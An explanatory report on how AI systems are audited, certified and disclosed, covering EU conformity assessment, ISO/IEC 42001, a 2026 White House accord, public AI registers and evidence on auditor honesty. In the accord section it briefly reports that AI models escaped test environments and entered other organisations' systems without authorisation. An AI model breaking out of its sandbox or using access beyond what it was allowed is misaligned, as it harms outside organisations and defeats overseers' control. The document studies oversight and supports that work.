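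Suppose a developer sells a system that picks out banned fans in a stadium crowd, and no harmonised standard exists for it. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the developer applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable answer. The notified body assesses the developer's quality management and then examines the system's technical documentation.

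The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run tests itself if the developer's tests are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means have failed, and must give reasons for the request. An auditor with these powers can find much that black-box testing would miss, but it starts from the developer's own account of the system.

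If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which is valid for up to four years for a stand-alone system. Otherwise it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the developer must retrain the system before reapplying. After approval, the developer must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, for which it can visit the developer's premises and retest the system.

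Few certifiers were ready for this work in 2026. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for amending the Act. In March, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a certifier's national authority must also notify the Commission of it before the certifier can issue certificates under the Act. To reduce the shortage, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. It gives these bodies 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act.

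### What a deployer can infer from the CE mark

A CE mark on the ranking tool is the developer's claim to comply with the Act. The employer can give that claim some weight, because the developer risks a large fine if it is false. On the stadium system, the notified body's identification number would follow the mark, so the stadium operator would know that an outsider took part in the assessment.

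The mark does not show the tool's impact ratio, and the Act sets no minimum ratio. But the instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The employer can then ask which applicants the developer tested it on, because a tool that worked well on applicants for office jobs in Germany may do worse with warehouse applicants in Spain.

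The assessment also applies only to a particular version and purpose. A developer must repeat it after a "substantial modification", but not after changes to a continuously learning system that the developer planned and documented at the start. The developer might not have considered the July update substantial, even though it cut the ratio from 0.88 to 0.65, and the employer's own monthly figures would then have been the only warning.

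An employer can also become responsible for the assessment itself. If it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs, the Act treats it as the developer of a high-risk system. The Act normally requires the chatbot's supplier to cooperate and hand over documentation, but not if the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then know little about the model inside the tool but still have to show that the tool complies.

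### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems and is open to both developers and deployers. A certified organisation must assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The standard also lists 38 controls, from data quality to the reporting of concerns, and an organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons.

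An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body. The auditors first read the organisation's documents and check whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The organisation must correct any serious failure they find before it can get the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year in between.

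ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets rules for certifiers of AI management systems. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems. Among other things, it specifies what the audit team must know about AI and how the certifier should work out the time an audit needs. The older standard already bars a certifier from certifying a management system within two years of providing consultancy on it to the client. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these rules and can withdraw their accreditation, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

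Even a careful certifier with no conflict of interest learns little about any one system. Suppose the employer runs 40 AI systems and the auditors pick six at random to see whether staff followed the procedures. There is a 15 per cent chance that they pick the ranking tool. If they pick it, they check whether the employer assessed and monitored it as its own procedures require. The standard does not prescribe an impact ratio, so an employer whose procedures track only the tool's speed and running costs may have complete documentation without ever measuring how women fare.

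The organisation proposes the scope of its certification. A bank could obtain a certificate that covers the team developing its customer chatbot but not its credit-scoring department. A buyer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the bank's website would not know that credit scoring was excluded. To reduce the risk of misreading, the rules for certifiers forbid clients to use the certification mark in a way that suggests that a product conforms.

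A certificate is still some evidence that the organisation would notice a problem and know who should respond. In the July episode, an employer with a working management system would probably have stopped the tool sooner than one without. An employer can reasonably prefer a certified supplier, but should also ask for test results for the tool itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company undertook to set up four layers of checks:

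1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, especially in relation to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. They should also keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
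4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The concern about hacking came from recent incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also reported testing incidents.

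The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

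These dates are awkward for auditors because a company may hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards for judging its controls. The company also writes those standards itself, so it could pass the audit by setting them low. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the audit. A company could therefore meet the December commitment just by signing a contract with an auditor.

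*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing the accord's deadlines. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely advertised an audit might break consumer protection law, but one that did nothing and made no false claims would only damage its reputation for keeping promises. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may make sense later.

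Deployers gain little directly from the accord. If the employer's ranking tool runs on an OpenAI model, an outside audit of that model's safeguards would cover some of what the employer cannot check itself. But the auditor reports to OpenAI's board, and discrimination is not among the risks named in the accord.

### Who vets the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope, receive a favourable report and still have met the same commitment as a company that paid for a thorough audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and outside reviews of the auditors' work.

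Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and her proposals would favour firms like hers over newer competitors. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025, so one of the six signatories is already a client. Her main point still holds, because the accord requires only "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and does not assign anyone to decide who qualifies. But accreditation would not necessarily fix the problem. Accountants know how to examine controls and records, while the specialists who can tell whether a model will break out of a test environment often work for small research organisations without accreditation. Desai accepts that neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole AI system.

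SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in February 2025, would instead have the state vet private certifiers. Under the spring 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies as *multistakeholder regulatory organisations* for renewable three-year terms. An applicant would have to submit a plan for keeping the risks of the AI it certifies at an acceptable level, and the attorney general would consider the applicant's independence from the AI industry. The designated bodies would set their own requirements, certify models and applications that met them, and withdraw certificates from those that no longer did.

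The bill would not require developers to take part. But if someone sued a developer over personal injury or property damage caused by a certified system, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This is a stronger incentive than the accord offers. It also makes a lenient certifier more harmful, because an undeserved certificate would both mislead buyers and weaken an injured person's case.

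Several bodies could compete for the same developers, so each would be tempted to require less of them than its rivals did. The bill's main safeguard was the attorney general's power to revoke a body's designation, for example if it lost its independence or its methods became outdated. To use that power in time to prevent harm, the attorney general's office would need staff who could recognise outdated methods.

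### Graded levels of assurance

An audit report may not show how little the auditor was able to check. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that every report state one of four *AI Assurance Levels*. The level indicates how much confidence the audit justifies, based on the auditor's access and how much the auditor had to accept without checking.

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
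|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | No |
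| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

An audit's level does not measure safety. A company could receive a clean report at AAL-1 and a damning one at AAL-2, because the second auditor saw documents that the first did not. For a buyer, a clean AAL-1 report means roughly that the auditor found no serious problem in what the company chose to show, which is useful to know. Requiring companies to print the level next to the result would make audit washing harder.

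Buyers may misread the scheme's levels, taking "level 1" as a low pass and "level 2" as a sign of a better product, and a company could advertise the depth of its audit while saying little about the findings. The two highest levels are still research goals. Until they become feasible, no auditor can rule out that a leading developer is seriously misleading it.

The proposal would create an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body, a non-profit, could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the co-authors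 work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and, like Desai, could gain from a larger market for audits.

### Public or private auditors

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, mainly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed to do the job. At the salaries it pays, the employer's state government would struggle to hire people who can examine a frontier model. Colorado's legislature funded less than half of one full-time post for its new law. The Omnibus promises the EU's AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

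Public auditors can also come under political pressure. The US government intervened in the xAI lawsuit, and a federal auditor under the same administration might not look for disparities between groups. Governments also use AI, and an agency that audits a police system may face pressure from the ministry that bought it.

A private auditor depends on its client's consent. A notified body has to give reasons for wanting to see a model, and the developer can withdraw its application if it dislikes the request. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its systems. It does not need the company's invitation to act on a complaint, and it can fine a company that refuses. These powers matter most when a company has something to hide and is least likely to choose a thorough auditor.

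EU law already limits the developer's choice of outside assessor in two cases. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of a notified body chosen by the developer. The Omnibus adds the second case, which covers systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large platforms and search engines. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work if the notified body does it badly.

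This arrangement will apply to few systems, because most stand-alone high-risk systems need no outside assessment and the Omnibus leaves most AI in regulated products to national authorities. As a model for wider use, it has an advantage over purely private auditing because the notified body has to satisfy the Commission to get more work, and over purely public auditing because the Commission does not have to employ every specialist itself. The Commission would still need enough experts to repeat some of the assessments itself, so that it can identify and dismiss careless auditors.

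## Duties to publish, and whether organisations meet them

Auditors and compliance staff usually report to managers, boards or regulators. If lawmakers also want applicants, journalists or voters to be informed, they have to require publication separately. They do this in four main ways, each for a different reader.

| Disclosure | Main readers | Typical contents | A real example |
|---|---|---|---|
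| Notice | The person affected | That the organisation uses AI, for what, and what the person can ask for | Signs at US airport checkpoints tell travellers that a camera will compare their face with their ID photo and that they may refuse |
| Summary on the deployer's website | Customers, applicants, campaigners | Systems and their purposes, or the results of an audit | The US Department of Labor's list of its AI uses, which includes a tool that strips out personal information |
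| Entry in a public register | Journalists, researchers, legislators | Purpose, data, supplier and degree of human control | New York City's entry for a tool that ranks child-abuse investigations |
| Safety framework or incident summary | Governments, safety researchers, business customers | The dangers a developer tests for, its safeguards, and what has gone wrong | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other risks |

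Applicants receive a notice at the right moment, but it covers only their own case. Campaigners can use a register to compare many deployers, but most registers list only public bodies, so few would include a private employer that uses a CV-ranking tool. New York City would require that employer to post a summary of its bias audit on its website.

### One entry in full

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2021 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. The child-welfare agency uses one to choose which investigations get an extra quality review, because it handles about 50,000 investigations a year and has the staff to review only about 3,000 this way. The tool estimates how likely each child is to suffer substantiated physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, and the agency reviews the cases with the highest estimates.

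The entry in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) is unusually informative. The agency built the tool itself, trained it on 815,284 records of closed investigations and tested it on another 205,241. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the agency does not use them to decide what services a family gets. But the entry omits the test result and does not compare error rates between families of different races. A lawyer or reporter could use it to work out which documents to request, but not to judge whether the tool works.

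### How complete the registers are

Measuring how complete a register is requires a second list of systems to compare it with, and few governments have compiled one.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they named 433. Only 5 per cent of these were in the Dutch algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe their algorithms. No law required registration at the time, so the figure mainly shows how few systems organisations register when they don't have to.

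In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) still described register entries as incomplete and purchased algorithms as a blind spot. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper de Volkskrant on 5 December that the Dutch benefits agency had not registered an algorithm it has used since 2022. The algorithm picks out parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser. The Court of Audit had warned in May 2025 that agency staff who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes, so parents deciding how much to tell an adviser would have had good reason to look the algorithm up.

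#### The US federal inventory

A 2022 statute requires US federal agencies to publish their AI uses every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The latest combined list, for 2025, has 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify that they use common commercial products instead of listing each use. They must still list any "high-impact" use, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

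The total number of reported uses depends on reporting rules as well as on how much AI the government uses. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, which accounted for about a quarter of the government-wide increase. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started to include research and development, and that its work had not changed much.

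For high-impact uses, agencies must also describe their safeguards, such as testing before use, monitoring and a way to appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. It also compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared on both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Agencies had stopped classing 32 of them as risky, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the stated reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

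That phrase is open to interpretation. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is hard to apply when a person and a system decide together, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many minor uses.

Auditors have found gaps in agencies' AI inventories from the start. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged 15 of 20 early inventories incomplete or inaccurate. It found that more than a quarter of the tax agency's entries did not explain how the AI was supposed to help, and that the agency had left out several tools for building criminal cases. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to FedScoop's report on another GAO review.

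#### The UK, the EU and New York City

British departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for explaining how and why a public body uses such a tool. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who oversaw its introduction, told the Open Government Partnership that a decision in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 in spring 2026.

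According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. Departments identified the tools themselves, so one with two records may use only two tools or may not have searched thoroughly. The target also excluded arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers.

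Developers will register their stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database. Public authorities that use these systems will also register, and their entries will include summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Police, migration and border authorities will register in a section closed to the public. Private deployers won't have to register, so a job applicant will be able to look up a tool that ranks candidates but not the companies that use it. The rules for these systems now start in December 2027, so there are no compulsory entries to count yet.

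New York City's agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported none, including the Department of Buildings and the Department of Probation. A tool counts only if it uses machine learning or similar methods and makes or assists decisions that materially affect the public.

Each agency applies these tests itself. An official from the city's technology office told a council member that his office asks agencies to certify their lists, but that agencies must identify the tools themselves (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). Agencies also don't have to disclose what they paid or who the subcontractors were, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024).

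### The Comptroller's audits in New York

In April 2025 the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, an elected official who audits state and local government, reported on four state agencies and the Office of Information Technology Services, which sets the state's AI policy. New York Public Personnel Law's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second* (2025) reproduces the findings. The technology office had no inventory of the state's AI and no way to check that agencies assessed risks, as its policy required.

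None of the four agencies had regularly reviewed its systems for accuracy and bias. The prison service used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls without measuring how often it was wrong. The Office for the Aging, which gives older people an AI companion device, was unsure whether the policy applied to it. The Department of Motor Vehicles had decided that its face recognition software was not AI, although the state's definition plainly covered it.

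The state published its first inventory on 30 December 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) counted 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The face recognition software was still missing, almost nine months after the auditors questioned its exemption. Zou also found in state contract records that the State Police used Dataminr, an AI service that watches for threats. The homeland security department had listed the same product, but the State Police did not appear in the inventory.

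The technology office had not validated the entries. Its director told legislators that the list was probably shorter than it should be, and that he didn't know whether agencies had withheld entries for privacy or safety reasons. In June 2026 the office dropped a rule that would have required certain agencies to assess risks jointly with it, so those agencies now assess risks largely alone.

New York City has published lists for longer, but the Comptroller's follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found some of the same problems. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations from 2023 and had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that risk assessments were voluntary or consultative and that the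 city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

The city's spokesman replied that the latest Local Law 35 report listed a record number of tools. That is true, but a growing list can still have large gaps. The city could answer the criticism better by searching its purchasing records for AI products, as Zou did with the state's, and comparing the results with the list. The obvious candidate to do this is the new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the city council wanted in place by June. It has six budgeted posts, but by the time of the audit the city had announced little about its work.

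### What developers of frontier models must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

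New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. According to *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments signed in March 2026. An oversight office in the state's financial regulator will start work at the same time.

An employer whose ranking tool runs on one of these models can check the documents to see whether the developer restricts the model's use in hiring and whether outsiders tested it. The employer will find little about how the model treats women's CVs, because both laws deal with catastrophes. California's incident summaries may not help much either, because they are anonymous and the employer can't tell from them whether its own supplier had the problem.

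### Who reads disclosures

Research on other small print suggests that few people will read a notice unless it interrupts them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. A larger share of job applicants would surely read a two-sentence notice above an application form, but many of those who did would have no other employer to apply to.

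*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' research for the UK government, found that people wanted information before or during their contact with an algorithm when they thought a lot was at stake, and expected less when the risk seemed low. This is a reason to work on notices about jobs and benefits before notices about chatbots. The finding is weak evidence of how people behave, because people in a discussion group have been asked to take an interest in the subject. A better test would randomly vary the notice and count how many applicants asked for a human review.

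Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers at a university centre found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). In March 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service evaluated whether its records increase public understanding and trust. It says it analysed published records, which could show whether the records are clear but not whether people trust the government more after reading them.

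Journalists read the registers. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) used the Local Law 35 report to inform New Yorkers about noise cameras and a system that analyses videos of idling cars. The state's inventory includes the Labor Department's use of Eightfold, a hiring platform facing a lawsuit over its screening practices. When a state senator asked the technology director about Eightfold at a budget hearing in February 2026, he answered that the Labor Department was responsible for the risk. The department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment, and it kept using the platform. Zou found legal disputes over two other listed products, but does not say that the inventory led to any of the three disputes.

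### Whether organisations change their systems

The clearest changes followed a federal deadline. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using them, and their public inventories were supposed to show the result. Responses varied widely, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found when it contacted 28 agencies:

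- The Department of Veterans Affairs described its safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and withdrew four others from deployment.
- The Department of Labor said that it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, so the safeguards no longer applied to them.
- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

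Homeland Security published an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had retired a CV-screening tool and the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had also moved a licence plate reader from deployment back to "pilot", and Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation. Both agencies had deleted their earlier descriptions of safeguards for these last two tools.

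Supporters of disclosure hope for changes like the retirements, but these are poor evidence that disclosure works. The agencies gave no reason for them, and the deadline came with an order to stop non-compliant uses, which could have had the same effect even if nothing had been published. The relabelling is more informative. When an agency chooses the label that triggers extra duties, changing the label can take less work than improving the system. Some downgrades may be correct, since an office assistant like Copilot often has no part in decisions about people. Outsiders could judge the downgrades more easily if agencies had to explain each one and keep the old entry online. People could see what Homeland Security had deleted only because of the January version of the inventory.

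The inventory also recorded some basic facts late. In January it listed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but the July version gives June 2025 as the date ICE started using it.

### Trade secrets, gaming and liability

Organisations that object to publication often cite trade secrets. The strength of this objection depends on what they would have to publish. A competitor could learn something from the ranking tool's exact formula, but could not rebuild the tool from its purpose, its data sources and an impact ratio of 0.88. The child-welfare entry in New York shows that an agency can describe a system in some detail without revealing how it weighs each factor.

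Gaming is a more serious worry for some systems. If a tax agency published the exact patterns that trigger an inspection, fraudsters would avoid them. Job applicants who learned that a tool marks down career breaks might disguise theirs, though the better remedy there is to fix the tool. Publishing results for whole groups, such as selection rates, gives an individual almost nothing to exploit.

The objection that publishing results exposes employers to lawsuits is harder to answer. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.72 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. Supporters of publication can reply that the employer is liable for discrimination whether or not it publishes. But if employers had to publish only what they had measured, they would have a stronger legal motive not to measure, the same motive that put off Cathy O'Neil's would-be clients. Lawmakers would therefore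 have to require the measurement as well.

Most schemes allow some secrecy. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets public bodies withhold information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game a process. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York State lets agencies ask to keep tools off its public inventory, and has not disclosed how many it left out. Publishing how many tools it left out for each agency would reveal very little about any tool and let legislators see which agencies to question.

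## Who pays the auditor, and evidence from other industries

The auditor who calculates an employer's published impact ratio usually works for the employer or for the tool's developer. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors in finance, pollution control and factory safety, where researchers have had longer to study whether the auditors tell the truth.

### The auditor's incentive

Suppose the ranking tool has failed its audit and only the auditor knows. If the auditor reports the failure, the employer may hire another firm next year. If the auditor passes the tool, the employer will probably stay, but somebody may discover the false pass. An auditor who cared only about money would gain from a false pass when

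$$\ell V > qF.$$

Here $\ell$ is the chance that the auditor loses the client by reporting honestly, $V$ is the future fees from that client, $q$ is the chance that someone catches a false pass, and $F$ is the penalty, including any business the auditor loses as a result.

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor who reports honestly has a 50% chance of losing a client worth $200,000 in future fees, an average loss of $100,000. An auditor who gives a false pass has a 2% chance of a $1 million penalty, an average loss of $20,000, and so is $80,000 better off lying. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five and recognises three-quarters of the false passes among them, the chance of a penalty rises to 15% and the average loss from lying rises to $150,000. The auditor is then $50,000 better off reporting honestly.

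The regulator could raise the penalty instead, but if an auditor has a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million, which is more than many small audit firms could pay.

If a proper audit costs $30,000 in staff time, an auditor can also save that money by inventing the result. The saving would exceed the $20,000 average penalty even if the employer could not replace the auditor, so that $\ell$ was zero. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client is therefore not enough if nobody re-checks the audits.

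Real auditors are less calculating than this. Some would refuse to lie at any price, and Brundage and colleagues point out that others may favour a client without realising it. They also note that evaluators of frontier AI depend on developers for access to future models, so even an evaluator who charges nothing risks losing that access by publishing a harsh report.

### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, well below the cost of taking the measurements.

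Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system. The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. Most were textile factories. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

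1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant. Plants under the old rules paid about $480 on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the re-checks, but not which plants the colleges would visit.
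4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit.

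| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors were clearly still inventing readings. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

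About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Any change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they argue that those readings were genuine.

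The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this, since moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half the limit.

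#### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules received all the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could take the extra money and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still attract business through their reputation.

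The bonus for accuracy gives the best clue to the effect of a single change. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. But the bonus started at the same time for everyone under the new rules, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which helped pay for the trial, reports that the regulator approved the changes and sat on the study team. A regulator that didn't want to know about false reports might get worse results from the same rules.

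### Financial audits in the United States

For two decades, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) have re-checked a selection of financial audits each year and counted those in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. According to Thomson Reuters, this deficiency rate for the four largest firms was 12 per cent in 2020, 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and 20 per cent in 2024. The 2025 rate was 8 per cent, ranging from 5 per cent at Deloitte and EY to 13 per cent at KPMG, according to Ho and Flook (2026), who cite the latest reports, published in August 2026.

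Inspectors find faults more often in the work of other auditors. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025. Regulators around the world found at least one fault in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

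The PCAOB (2026) cautions that a company's accounts may be correct even if the audit was deficient, so a deficient audit is not necessarily a false pass. For example, an auditor who failed to check a warehouse's stock has done poor work even if all the stock was there.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent rather than 8 per cent, and puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The article suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient, but acknowledges that this explanation is speculative. The government agency that oversees the PCAOB had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can contest draft findings in private.

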